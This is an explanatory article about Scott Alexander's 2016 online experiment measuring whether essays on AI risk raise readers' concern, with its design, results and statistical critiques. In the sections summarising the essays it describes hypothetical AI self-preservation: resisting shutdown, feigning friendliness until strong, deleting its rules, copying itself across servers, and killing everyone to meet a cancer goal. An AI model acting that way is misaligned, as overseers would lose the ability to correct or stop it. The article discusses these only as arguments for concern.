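# Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment on whether essays change minds about AI risk

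## The question in 2016, the five essays and the design

In September and October 2016, Scott Alexander ran an online experiment to test whether reading a single essay changes people's minds about AI risk, the possibility that AI much more capable than people causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist, and the participants were readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. Each read one of five essays, four arguing for concern and one on another subject, and then rated their concern from 1 to 10. On average, it rose by about half a point. Alexander had been trying to write a persuasive essay on AI risk himself, but he explained in the invitation, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, that plenty already existed and he thought he should find out whether any of them was better before promoting his own. He was also curious whether persuasive essays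 work at all, and whether anyone can measure their effect.

In 2016 the case for AI risk drew heavily on *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) credits the book, more than any other, with moving the subject from "silly" to "serious". Miles Brundage reviewed it respectfully in the journal *Futures*, in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Still, when Alexander reviewed a later book on the subject in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he remembered Bostrom as having been in a very precarious position with a "crazy-sounding warning". By 2016 people who worried about AI could cite Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and in March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by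 four games to one. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, however, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Existing AI systems were poor evidence either way, so the case for AI risk rested mostly on extrapolation and thought experiments. Alexander (2016) conceded in *Superintelligence FAQ* that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

### Four essays for concern

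The four authors who argued for concern made much the same case. They argued that people will probably build human-level AI, which may then become superintelligent, perhaps very quickly. Nothing guarantees that its goals will suit us, they said, and if its goals conflict with ours, we will lose. The authors differed in style, length and emphasis.

Tim Urban's essay was the famous one. He published the first of the two parts of *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) on 22 January 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why, which Knowledge at Wharton called "quirky, stick-figure-illustrated, popular". By May, Luke Muehlhauser thought the two parts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since a 2006 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he agreed with Urban in general but listed many details he wanted corrected.

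Urban starts with history, asking how far into the future you would have to carry someone before the shock killed them. In the text that Gizmodo Australia republished, he calls that distance a Die Progress Unit and says it shrank from over 100,000 years for hunter-gatherers to about 12,000 after the invention of farming and a couple of hundred for a person from 1750. He then turns to AI that improves itself. Jason Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, picked out the central passage, in which an AI at the level of a "village idiot" works on its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's, after which the work gets easier and the AI makes larger and larger leaps. In the sequel on Wait But Why (2015), "Our Immortality or Extinction", Urban follows Bostrom in sorting all possible outcomes into two broad kinds, immortality and extinction. He pictures extinction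 as the ground below a balance beam that 99.9 percent of species have already fallen off.

Product Hunt lists the two parts at a combined 23,532 words, about an hour and a half of reading. Alexander gave only the first part's title in his results. But he referred to "a 20,000 word essay", and at least one reader of Urban's essay mocked its talk of immortality, so he had probably posted both parts.

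Lyle Cantor estimated that his essay, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", was a fifth as long as the others, though one reader still found it "long, wordy, and dry". He wrote in an academic style. Several readers singled out a sentence that describes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applying John von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics to the likely behavior of rational machines. Cantor's main example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world to make more of them. In the comments, he explained that he would state a claim, raise and answer the most common objection, and then move on to the next claim. He thought the main obstacle for most readers was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can have more or less any final goal, including a stupid one.

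Michael Cohen wrote his essay, "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", partly because Urban's had failed to convince him and he wanted something more rigorous. He sketched his reasoning for other participants on Slate Star Codex, under the name Coco. He argued that a human-level AI can write code and has a reason to improve itself, because more intelligence will help it reach any goal, and that each improvement makes the next one easier. Once superintelligent, it could hack, program and earn money online better than any person, and it could copy itself onto hundreds of thousands of servers, after which nobody could turn off every copy. His essay includes a sample plan of this kind. When a participant objected that the plan needed thousands of apparently suicidal human helpers, Cohen answered that an electrician hired for a job doesn't ask whether he is part of a machine's plan. The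 original essay ended with a list of common objections and links to his replies, but Alexander cut the list from the version participants read.

Alexander's own entry was a draft of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which answers a skeptical reader's numbered questions in plain, slightly jokey prose and runs to several thousand words. A large part of it concerns fast takeoff, a very quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which Alexander puts at days or weeks. He imagines an AI that starts the year making breakthroughs in AI research at a rate of forty a year, or one every nine days, and gets about a tenth faster with each. The waits shrink from 9 days to 8.1, then 7.3, and by the end of March there is a breakthrough every second, because the sum 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … never passes 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 days. This result depends on the speedup staying at a tenth. If each breakthrough is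 harder to find than the last, by enough to cancel the gain in speed, the waits stop shrinking and there is no explosion. Alexander offers the loop as a possibility to worry about and doesn't claim to have proved it.

### An AI told to cure cancer

Later in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he asks why a superintelligence would ever be hostile if computers do what we tell them and we could tell this one to do something good, like curing cancer.

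Nobody can give the machine a list of steps, because anyone who knew the steps could cure cancer without it. The programmers have to give it a goal and let it work out the steps. It also needs a way to choose between methods. Suppose research on protein folding is very likely to cure half of all cancers, and genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure nine-tenths of them. If "very likely" means 90 percent and "moderately likely" means 60 percent (Alexander gives no figures), the expected shares cured are 45 and 54 percent, so genetic engineering is the better choice. The goal is now roughly to have as little cancer as possible, as soon as possible, with as high a chance of success as possible.

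A system able to break into a nuclear base could launch the missiles and kill everyone. This would reduce cancer to zero, work very fast, and be nearly certain to succeed, and medicines do worse on all three counts. A human planner would never consider this because people weigh thousands of other things without noticing, but the system's goal includes none of them.

Alexander agrees that an AI that clever would know we didn't mean that, but he argues that knowing what somebody meant is different from caring about it. Similarly, we know the sex drive evolved because it leads to reproduction, and we use contraception anyway.

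He then goes through the obvious remedies. One is to switch the machine off, but a machine that is off cannot cure cancer, so a plan that prevents the shutdown scores better than one that allows it. He relies here on Omohundro's argument that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals of surviving, keeping the current goal and gaining power. Another remedy is to test the system while it is still weak. Good behavior at that stage would prove little, because a human-level AI with a bad goal would do best to look friendly until it was stronger, and in any case it would have no better option than ordinary cancer research.

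He argues that rules would not work any better. If the programmers forbid killing, the machine can obey and have a 50 percent chance of finding a cure within five years, or it can delete the rule and be certain of success today. If they forbid deleting the rule, it can build a copy of itself that lacks the rule. If they forbid copies, it can look for loopholes, such as whether releasing a deadly virus counts as killing when the virus causes the deaths. A stricter rule against causing any death would also rule out the real cure, because among a million people saved, one will go on to commit murder. And if the programmers ask for whatever they want, the quickest way to satisfy them may be to change what they want.

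Alexander's preferred answer is a machine that understands and shares human morality, which philosophers have tried and failed to define for thousands of years.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system is powerful enough to reach the missiles. Alexander argues for this separately, saying that a program on the internet could spread itself to every computer in the world. The second is that the system pursues one narrow goal to the limit, which he mostly stipulates. One participant on Slate Star Codex asked what kind of organization would give such a lazy request to a machine that could get at nuclear weapons. This is a fair complaint about the example, but it weakens the general worry less, because that worry requires only that people leave out something important when they write the goal down.

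### The control essay

The fifth essay was on an unrelated subject. The physicist Sean Carroll had posted *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) on his blog, Preposterous Universe, a month before, on 22 August. It responds to the argument that advanced civilizations will probably simulate many others, so most observers live in simulations and we probably do too. Carroll objects that a simulated civilization has less computing power than the one simulating it, so at some depth people can't run worthwhile simulations. By the argument's own logic, most observers live at that bottom level, so we should expect to be there. But then we couldn't run worthwhile simulations, which contradicts the argument's starting assumption that simulating a civilization is easy. Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false, and he mainly suspects the premise that we should regard ourselves as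 typical observers.

Alexander had written a response to the piece, *The View From Ground Level*, on Slate Star Codex. He called it his placebo. Its readers took the same survey and also read something speculative by a clever person online, so if the survey alone changed people's answers, theirs should change too. It was much shorter than the other essays, though, at 733 words by one participant's count.

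### Who read what

Alexander posted the invitation on 22 September 2016. He welcomed everyone, "especially especially" people who thought AI risk was stupid. Participants didn't have to finish the essay, because he regarded holding a reader's attention as part of being persuasive. The sample consisted of blog readers who chose to take part, 3,627 people by a reader's count.

There were two survey forms, one for surnames from A to M and one for N to Z. On each form, the last digit of a participant's birth date determined which essay they were given. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 0 and 1 led to Urban's essay, 2 and 3 to Alexander's FAQ, 4 and 5 to Cantor's essay, 6 and 7 to Cohen's, and 8 and 9 to Carroll's.

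A textbook experiment would have used a computer to assign people to groups at random, but assigning them by birth date works nearly as well. Nobody chooses their birth date, and people born on the 14th have no reason to worry more about AI than people born on the 17th. Age, profession, temperament and prior reading should therefore be spread evenly across the five groups, apart from chance differences. With around 700 people in each group, those differences should be small, and statisticians can calculate how small. They call a difference statistically significant when it is larger than chance would usually produce. The method did depend on honesty, since participants supplied their own digit.

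Alexander's phrase "birth dates" could equally mean the day of the month or the year, and participants who had seen the form described it both ways. If he meant the day, the last digits 0 and 1 cover seven of the 31 possible days and every other pair covers six, so about 21 percent of participants would have been assigned Urban's essay and just under 20 percent each of the others. If he meant the year, each group held people from two neighboring birth years in every decade, and the groups may have differed slightly in age. Neither would matter much, because averages can be compared between groups of unequal size, and a year or two of age seems unlikely to change anyone's view of superintelligence.

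Surnames are a cruder way to divide people. One reader found that 62.9 percent of people with one of the thousand most common surnames fall between A and M, and another suspected that the split would also follow ethnicity. Fortunately, the experiment used surnames only to choose who got a pretest, not to assign essays.

About half the participants rated their views both before reading (the pretest) and just after (the posttest). Judging by their comments, these were the people from N to Z. The others gave ratings only afterwards, which puzzled some of them. One asked how this could measure persuasion, then looked at the other form and understood. Alexander worried that people would anchor on their first answer and produce a demand effect, in which they change their answers because they sense what the experimenter hopes to see, without changing their beliefs. Someone who has just put down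 a 5 and then reads thousands of words about extinction can guess that the experimenter hopes for a 6. People without a pretest had no earlier answer to adjust, but their group could only be compared with the control group. Using both forms let Alexander look at change within people as well as differences between groups, and check whether the pretest itself made any difference. Psychologists call this a Solomon design, though they would normally assign the pretest at random too.

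### The questions and the checks

Alexander chose his primary outcome in advance. It was the question "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Choosing beforehand matters because a researcher who asks many questions and picks the main one afterward can usually find one whose answers changed. Five secondary questions covered the steps of the argument: how likely we are to invent human-level AI before 2100, how likely such an AI is to become superintelligent within 30 years, how likely it is to do so within one year, whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, and whether a hostile one would defeat us.

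Alexander used the one-year question to measure belief in fast takeoff, but a yes could also describe what he calls a moderate takeoff. His example of one in the FAQ is an AI that is still duller than a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066. The hostility question covered any conflict with human interests, "given no particular efforts to avert this", so a person could answer 9 and still not worry, trusting that somebody would make the effort. The ten-point scale was not a scale of probabilities, though at least one participant read it as one and would have preferred percentages.

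About a month later, Alexander asked everyone to take a follow-up survey. 2,347 people answered, fewer than in the first survey, a loss known as attrition. He hoped to run another round after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read but would still know their birth date.

He had put all five essays on his own site without their authors' names, so that readers would judge the content and not the writer's reputation or the color of the page. Afterwards 67 percent said they had no idea who wrote the essay they read, 23 percent had vague guesses, and about 10 percent were fairly sure. Urban's essay still contained links to his other writing, including some to Wait But Why. The 10 percent is an average over the five essays, and people assigned Urban's may well have recognized the author more often than that, as may those assigned Alexander's who read him every week.

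Seventy percent of participants said they had finished the reading, and another 22 percent said they had read at least half. Alexander doubted some of these answers, remarking that a lot of people could apparently get through 20,000 words in ten minutes. That is 2,000 words a minute, the top of the range for contestants at speed-reading championships, who may take in only about half of what they read. Some participants had innocent reasons for overstating how much they had read. One had skimmed parts and answered "all" because the form offered nothing closer, and others had skipped arguments they already knew. The 70 percent is best taken as the share who reached the end, whether or not they read everything, and it combines people who finished Carroll's 733 words with people who finished Urban's much longer essay.

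## What the October 2016 results showed

Alexander published his results on Slate Star Codex on 24 October 2016, a month after the invitation. Readers' average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale between the pretest and the posttest. The average would have risen by the same amount if half the readers had moved up one point and the other half had not changed their answers.

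All five groups finished with an average between 5 and 6, so even the most successful essay left its readers less than a point above the control group. The gaps look wide on Alexander's chart because, as he pointed out, he cut off the lower part of the vertical axis. Taken together, readers of the four AI-risk essays were still significantly more concerned than the control group, who had read Carroll on simulations. The four essays did not differ significantly from one another. One may have been a little better than the rest, but chance could explain the differences Alexander saw. Taking the pretest mattered little, so he combined both halves of the sample.

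### The rise and the control group

The half-point rise may not all be due to the essays, because answers can drift between two surveys for other reasons. People may think harder about the questions the second time, or a page of questions about AI may make the subject seem more important. To find the effect of the arguments, you have to subtract the change among Carroll's readers from the change in the AI-risk groups. The groups should have been alike to begin with, so comparing their posttest averages should give the same result, apart from chance.

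Medical researchers often get this wrong. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, the statisticians Bland and Altman (2011) describe a trial of an anti-aging cream in which wrinkles improved by 43 percent with the cream and 22 percent with a placebo. The improvement was significant with the cream but not with the placebo, and the cream became famous as the first one proven to work. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant.

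Bland and Altman then simulated 10,000 trials of two groups of 30 people, with no difference between the treatments. They set the average rise in every group to 0.5, coincidentally the same as Alexander's figure. In 37 percent of the trials, one group's rise was significant and the other's wasn't, so a careless researcher would have reported a difference between the treatments. If each group has a probability P of showing a significant rise, the probability that exactly one of them does is 2P(1 − P). Here P was 0.75, which gives 37.5 percent. When they compared the two groups directly, they got a false positive in only 4.6 percent of trials.

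Alexander compared his groups directly, so he had good grounds for saying that the essays had an effect, but he was less clear about its size. He seems to have averaged the 0.5 rise over all participants, including the fifth who read Carroll as a control. If the AI-risk groups rose by *a* and the control group by *c*, then 0.8*a* + 0.2*c* = 0.5, and the effect of the arguments, *a* − *c*, is 0.625 − 1.25*c*. Alexander's write-up doesn't give *c*, but the effect would be a little over 0.6 if the control group didn't move, and under 0.4 if it rose by 0.2.

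A reader supplied the nearest thing to a breakdown. Gazeboist, who had come away from Alexander's FAQ less convinced than before, asked how many others had reacted that way, since an essay that wins some people over and puts off just as many isn't persuasive. PedroS replied with these figures:

| Essay | Anti-persuaded | No change | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
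| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

In the first four rows, nearly two-thirds of the essays' readers count as persuaded, but so does 50.4 percent of the control group, which read an essay that doesn't argue about AI risk. The gap is about 13 percentage points, or roughly one reader in eight. Nearly all of it comes from fewer AI-risk essay readers reporting "no change", since about 5 percent of people became less convinced with or without an AI-risk essay.

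PedroS did not say which answer these figures are based on, but it probably wasn't the primary outcome alone. Across all five groups, about 61 percent of people count as persuaded and 5 percent as anti-persuaded. If each of them had moved by only one point, average concern would have risen by 0.56, already more than Alexander's 0.5, and Alexander mentions people who jumped by three points or more. PedroS may have used another question or combined several. Whatever the measure was, ordinary inconsistency can't explain the control group's results, because careless answers should go down about as often as up, and in that group nine times as many went up as down.

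The choice of control essay could also have distorted the gap. In the comments on the original Slate Star Codex invitation, a reader called Diadem reported that Carroll's essay had lowered their estimate of AI risk "by a lot". Another control reader, Marie, found a new argument in it, that people might be incapable of simulating human-level intelligence. If many others reacted like this, the comparison would make the AI-risk essays look more persuasive than they were. Few probably did, since by PedroS's figures only 5.5 percent of control readers became less convinced. Still, it would have been cleaner to add a group who answered the surveys and read nothing, as the commenter Thecommexokid proposed.

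### The steps of the argument

Alexander also gave average answers to his five secondary questions:

| How likely is it that... | Pretest | Posttest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
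| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

All the changes were significant except the one that was zero. But these are again changes over time, and Alexander gave no control figures for comparison.

He suggested reading the questions as a series of claims that must all be true before AI risk is worth worrying about. The claims together can't be more probable than the least probable one, and they are usually much less probable. If an average of 5.9 meant 59 percent, for example, the posttest answers without the one-year question would multiply to 0.59 × 0.73 × 0.68 × 0.71, or about 21 percent, and the pretest answers to about 18 percent. Replacing the 30-year question with the one-year question would lower the posttest figure to 15 percent.

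However, participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Very unlikely") to 10 ("Very likely") rather than giving probabilities. The commenter switchnode wondered whether a 1 meant 14 percent, 1 percent or a hundredth of a percent. This matters because, on the questions switchnode checked, 15 to 20 percent of people had chosen a 1 or a 10. It is safer to use the averages only to see which claims people doubted most.

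By that standard, participants were least convinced that human-level AI would arrive before 2100 and that takeoff would be fast. The midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale is 5.5, so the average participant began barely on the side of human-level AI this century and slightly against superintelligence within a year of it. Alexander found this "kind of encouraging", because the case for AI risk doesn't strictly depend on either claim. An AI built in 2150 could be as dangerous as one built in 2050, and a takeoff that lasted 20 years would still end in superintelligence. He had expected more resistance to the claims that AI would eventually become superintelligent and that a war with it would go very badly for people.

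Alexander's reading assumes that the one-year question measured belief in fast takeoff. But a commenter, alexmennen, had given it a low rating and still thought a fast takeoff likely. The abilities that set one off might lie well above the human level, so researchers could need more than a year to reach them from human-level AI, and progress after that could be very fast. Another reader, roystgnr, suggested a possible reason for the delay. The first human-level AI might need one of the world's ten biggest supercomputers, at tens of thousands of dollars a day. Costs would have to fall about a hundredfold before the AI's work on itself could dwarf the work of human researchers, and at historical rates that takes roughly a decade. So some believers in fast takeoff probably gave the question a low rating, and the average of 4.8 may understate how many there were.

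Accepting the steps of the argument did not always lead to concern. One reader found four people in the data who rated human-level AI, hostility and human defeat at 10 but their overall concern at 1 or 2, perhaps because they trusted somebody to prevent that outcome.

Alexander checked whether particular essays had made readers more convinced of particular steps in the argument. For example, his own FAQ emphasizes fast takeoff, and Cantor's essay emphasizes why an intelligent machine could have a stupid goal, so their readers might have changed their answers most on the matching questions. He was slightly surprised to find little evidence of this. He thought people who became more worried in general might have raised their answers at every step. If so, the secondary answers partly reflect a general mood about AI and are weak evidence of which arguments worked. But the data were too noisy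 for him to be sure.

### Newcomers to the subject

Alexander had hoped to learn which essay was best for people new to AI risk, but only about 2 percent of the participants, who came from his blog, had never heard of the debate. Another 60 percent said they knew it at least pretty well. He settled for looking at the 38 percent who claimed "a little familiarity". Their concern rose by an average of 0.8 points.

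Alexander judged that the newcomers' rise of 0.8 wasn't very different from the overall 0.5, given the smaller sample, and concluded that their minds had changed no more than anyone else's. That seems hasty, because the 0.5 includes the newcomers. If they were 38 percent of the people and rose by 0.8, everyone else rose by only about 0.3, so the newcomers moved roughly two and a half times as far. They may have had more room to move, because people who knew less about AI risk also tended to be less concerned. Without the matching control figures, nobody can tell how much of the 0.8 came from the essays. Still, the results suggest that newcomers were easier to persuade, as Alexander had expected.

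The correlation between familiarity and concern was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that differences in familiarity go with about 22% of the variation in concern. Alexander attributed the correlation to people studying AI risk because they already think it matters. Reading about it may also make people worry, and a correlation can't separate the two effects. An experiment can, and in this one a single essay moved people by about half a point.

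### A month later

By the follow-up, the average rating had fallen about 0.2 points from the posttest, leaving 0.3 of the original 0.5-point increase. Alexander wrote that about two-thirds of the effect remained, excluding one group whose ratings had dropped further. The AI-risk readers were still significantly more concerned than the control group. This comparison is more useful than the change over time, because news about AI or second thoughts about the scale could have shifted both groups' answers over the month. The figures for people with only a little familiarity with the topic were noisier but seemed to follow the same pattern.

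The group that dropped further had read Cantor's essay. Alexander attributed this to noise. A commenter called Sonata Green objected that, on the chart, Cantor's readers were now closer to the control group than to the readers of the other three essays. Green asked how the smaller gap, between Cantor's readers and the control group, could be a real effect if the larger one was noise.

A partial answer is that Alexander had planned from the start to compare the essays with the control, but singled out Cantor's group only after seeing that it had done worst. One of four groups always does worst, so he was right to demand stronger evidence before drawing any conclusion from it. He may also have tested the four essays together against the control, in which case Cantor's might not have passed the test alone. But if it did pass alone, Sonata Green had a point, and the essay's poor result deserved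 more attention than it got by being called "noise". Cantor thought his results were not too bad for such a short essay.

### Alexander's conclusions

Alexander concluded that, at least on this subject, "there might be a modest but useful effect from trying to persuade people". One reader replied that the effect might equally be modest and bad, if AI risk was not worth bothering about. The experiment could only show whether people had changed their views, not whether they had moved in the right direction.

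Alexander was more tentative about which essay to send people. His own was somewhat underrepresented among readers whose concern had risen by three points or more, and the gains from Cantor's had lasted poorly. That left Urban's and Cohen's. Some participants had written that Cohen's actively repulsed them, while Alexander thought Urban's blog, Wait But Why, "seems pretty good". He suggested sending people Urban's essay but admitted that he risked "overinterpreting noise".

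Counting big jumps makes sense if people act on a worry only once it is strong. Otherwise several small rises matter as much as one large one. A commenter, Michael_S, asked whether this was the reasoning, and proposed that future experiments give readers something to do, such as donating to a charity. Few readers might do it, judging by the traffic figures Cohen posted from his own website. Since Alexander had published his results, 349 people had visited the home page and 16 had opened the page called "What can I do?"

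Cohen was also puzzled to hear that his essay had repulsed people, because the complaints he had seen were about Urban's. Most criticism of his own was in the survey's private comment box. One participant explained that the jokes and pictures had felt condescending. PedroS's figures don't support choosing Urban over Cohen either. Cohen's essay had the largest share of persuaded readers and the smallest share of anti-persuaded ones, at 4.3 percent. Urban's had the largest anti-persuaded share, at 7.2 percent. If about 360 readers of each essay took the pretest, the difference is about ten people.

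## Objections to the results and how far they hold

The experiment's main critics were the readers who argued over which essay to recommend. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, they raised most of the objections a journal's referees would have raised, and Alexander answered some of them.

### Politeness

In the comments on Slate Star Codex, suntzuanime objected that participants "weren't blinded". Readers of the AI-risk essays knew which way Alexander hoped they would move, and Carroll's readers could tell that they were in the control group. Part of the difference between the groups might then be a demand effect, with people politely saying "yeah I guess" instead of "I dunno maybe".

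Alexander replied that the control readers hadn't found it so easy to tell, since he kept getting comments from people who didn't understand what their essay had to do with AI risk. Another commenter, Siah Sargus, then asked the control readers. Of the six who answered, three hadn't suspected anything, one had suspected but wasn't sure, and two had known. One of those two, flockoflambs, was glad not to have to think and just repeated what they could remember of their pretest answers.

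The control readers' confusion helps Alexander less than he suggested. His invitation on Slate Star Codex said he was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk, so even a puzzled control reader could guess what he hoped to see. A general wish to please him would have raised the ratings in all five groups, and comparing the AI-risk groups with the control removes that effect. But the comparison can't remove a pressure that people feel only after reading an argument. A commenter called sconn felt this pressure on the posttest, thinking they had to show at least some increase or they would look "unacceptably unswayed by argument". Another reader thought this audience was especially likely to want to appear reasonable.

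Alexander's other defense was that half the sample had taken no pretest. Their results were much the same as everyone else's, so people probably weren't just adding a point to an earlier answer. But suntzuanime pointed out that this doesn't answer the original objection, because a reader who hesitates between 5 and 6 can choose 6 out of courtesy without having seen the question before.

The control group's answers should give some idea of how strong the general pressure was. In PedroS's table, 50.4 percent of control readers count as persuaded, but missing pretest answers may have inflated that figure. PedroS didn't say how they handled people with no pretest. A spreadsheet treats an empty cell as zero in a subtraction, so if those people were included, they would all have counted as persuaded, whichever essay they read. If the figure is right, something other than argument made half the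 people who read about simulations more worried about AI.

If readers without a pretest made up 45 percent of each group, removing them would leave 5.4 percent of the full control group who went up, 5.5 percent who went down and 44.1 percent who stayed put. About a tenth of the pretested control readers would then have risen, a tenth fallen and four-fifths given the same answer twice, as one would expect from ordinary inconsistency. In the AI-risk groups, about a third would have risen and a tenth fallen. The gap in the share persuaded would then be about 23 percentage points instead of 13. This is a guess about how the data were handled, but it would explain why so many control readers seemed to move, and nearly all in one direction.

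Even then, the experiment can't distinguish persuasion from the kind of obligation sconn described. suntzuanime wondered whether the results would replicate if someone "less beloved" than Alexander ran the study. Another reader suspected that arguments for almost any position would have a similarly small effect, and Autolykos jokingly replied that they needed a control essay on the existential risk posed by giant space hamsters. That would be a good design, because if such an essay raised people's concern about hamsters by 0.3 points, a similar amount of the AI-risk effect might be compliance.

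The follow-up a month later is the best evidence against politeness as the whole explanation. By then sconn had forgotten their earlier answers, and any obligation other participants felt toward an essay should also have faded, but the AI-risk groups were still ahead of the control. Politeness probably explains some of the half point, though it's hard to see how it could explain all of it.

### Attention without argument

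Salem thought the most obvious reading of the results was that logical arguments hadn't persuaded anyone. If four different essays work equally well, perhaps just reading about AI risk makes it come to mind more easily and so seem more important. Spookykou suggested that making people read the words "AI risk" over and over might be enough.

The equal results are poor evidence that the essays did nothing. All four made much the same case, so they should have had similar effects if that case was persuasive.

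Still, Salem could be right, because Carroll's readers, unlike the others, got no argument for concern and also didn't spend half an hour thinking about AI catastrophes. To separate these two effects, Alexander would have needed an essay of similar length that described the same imagined disasters without arguing for concern, such as a neutral history of the debate. If its readers became as concerned as Urban's, attention would be enough to explain the change, but if they stayed level with Carroll's, the arguments mattered.

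An essay against worrying would be an even better test, since extra attention should raise concern while a good argument should lower it. Such an essay might have been hard to find. When Reasoner asked for the most persuasive one, other commenters offered a set of interviews with AI researchers and a one-paragraph argument about diminishing returns to intelligence research. One of them thought there was little incentive to write such an essay.

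The answers to the secondary questions weakly suggest that the arguments themselves persuaded readers. If the essays had only made AI seem more alarming in general, every answer should have gone up, but the rating for human-level AI becoming superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3, even though it had room to rise. The effect also lasted longer than you would expect if the essays had only made people think about the subject briefly.

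But attention can also have lasting effects. A reader called Unirt, who first came across the subject in Urban's essay well before the experiment, said it was good at inspiring people to look for more serious texts. After the first survey, one participant bought and read Bostrom's book, though they found it overwrought and not very convincing. Someone who wants more people to think about AI risk may not mind which process is at work, but it matters to anyone deciding what to write. If attention is enough, a page might do as well as Urban's 23,000 words, but Alexander's experiment doesn't settle whether it is.

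### Were the essays equally good?

Alexander found no significant difference between the four AI-risk essays, but the experiment might have been too small to detect one. The result therefore doesn't show that the essays worked equally well.

With 3,627 people in five groups, there were about 725 in each. Alexander's write-up doesn't give the standard deviation of the ratings, which is roughly how far a typical person's rating lies from the average. Suppose it was 2.5 points. Chance would then typically move a group's average by 2.5/√725, or 0.093 points. For the difference between two groups, the figure is √2 times as large, or 0.131. About 95 percent of chance differences fall within 1.96 times that, which gives a margin of 0.26 points. (If the standard deviation was really 2, the margin is 0.21, and if it was 3, it is 0.31.)

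That margin is about half the size of the whole effect. If Urban's essay really raised concern by 0.6 points and Cantor's by 0.4, Urban's would be 50% more effective, but an experiment this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Anyone who tests all six pairs of essays should also set a stricter standard, which raises the difference needed for significance to about 0.35 points. Even with four equally effective essays, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by 0.2 points by chance.

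Alexander could rule out one essay being far better than the rest, but not a smaller difference that would still matter to someone choosing which essay to send to a million people. His comparison of all four essays with the control is more reliable, because it compares about 2,900 people with 725 and has a margin of 0.20.

Alexander could have made the test more sensitive by giving everybody a pretest. Ratings differ much more between people than they do for one person over an hour, so changes vary less than ratings do. If the ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes would be 2.5 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 1.6, and the margin of error for the difference between two essays would shrink from 0.26 to 0.16. He gave up some of this precision to guard against demand effects.

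The follow-up had only about 470 people per group, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups grows to 0.32. This helps settle Sonata Green's objection that Alexander couldn't treat the drop among Cantor's readers as noise while accepting the smaller gap between them and the control group as real.

To be significantly above the control on its own, Cantor's group had to be at least 0.32 points higher. If Green read the chart correctly, the other essay groups were more than 0.32 above Cantor's, so they would have had to be more than 0.64 above the control. But the essays' effect on the first day was probably a little over 0.6 at most, unless the control readers had become less concerned, and about a third of it had gone by the follow-up. That leaves the other essay groups around 0.4 above the control and Cantor's less than 0.2 above it, well short of the 0.32 needed.

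Most likely, then, Alexander had tested the four essays together, and his sentence about all the groups claimed too much. Green was right that Alexander's two statements don't fit together. Alexander may well have been right about the noise, but if so, he had no good evidence that Cantor's essay by itself had a lasting effect.

### The people who didn't come back

The follow-up had 35 percent fewer participants than the first survey. A commenter called Danielfrank wondered whether the people who dropped out had found the idea of AI risk nauseating and didn't want to think about it any more. If so, their absence might have created the apparent effect without the essays persuading anyone.

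Alexander answered that the half-point rise took place between the pretest and the posttest, which were on the same day. Dropping out in October could not change the ratings people had given in September, so attrition at the follow-up doesn't affect that rise.

Some people may have dropped out earlier without being counted, because Alexander used Google Forms, which sends nothing until a person submits the form. Someone who opened Urban's essay, saw how long it was and closed the page would not appear in the data, whereas Carroll's readers had only 733 words to read. Deiseach, who did finish Urban's essay, said they would have dismissed it as nonsense after two paragraphs if they hadn't forced themselves to continue. If one in ten readers of the AI-risk essays quit this way, and their concern would have averaged two points below that of those who stayed, the average concern measured in the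 AI-risk groups would be 0.2 points too high.

The pretest protects against most of this. When a skeptic leaves, both of their ratings are missing from the data, so their absence can't raise anyone else's rating. Since people with and without a pretest gave similar results, early departures probably didn't produce much of the same-day effect.

Attrition is a more serious problem for the claim that two-thirds of the effect lasted. For example, the essays might have raised concern by 0.6 points on average, but by 0.8 among the people who later came back and only 0.23 among those who didn't. If the people who came back were 0.4 points above the control group a month later, two-thirds of the effect would seem to have lasted, even though they had lost half of theirs. The claim could also understate how much lasted, if the people who avoided the follow-up were the most frightened. Alexander could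 have checked for this by looking at the posttest ratings of only those who returned.

Many of the participants who didn't take the follow-up survey may have missed it for reasons that had little to do with their views on AI. Alexander posted it on 20 October and the results four days later, and a participant called Adam, who didn't read the blog regularly, hadn't seen it in time. If most of the missing participants were like Adam, the follow-up would overrepresent Alexander's most devoted readers, who may also be the most willing to be convinced by essays he gave them.

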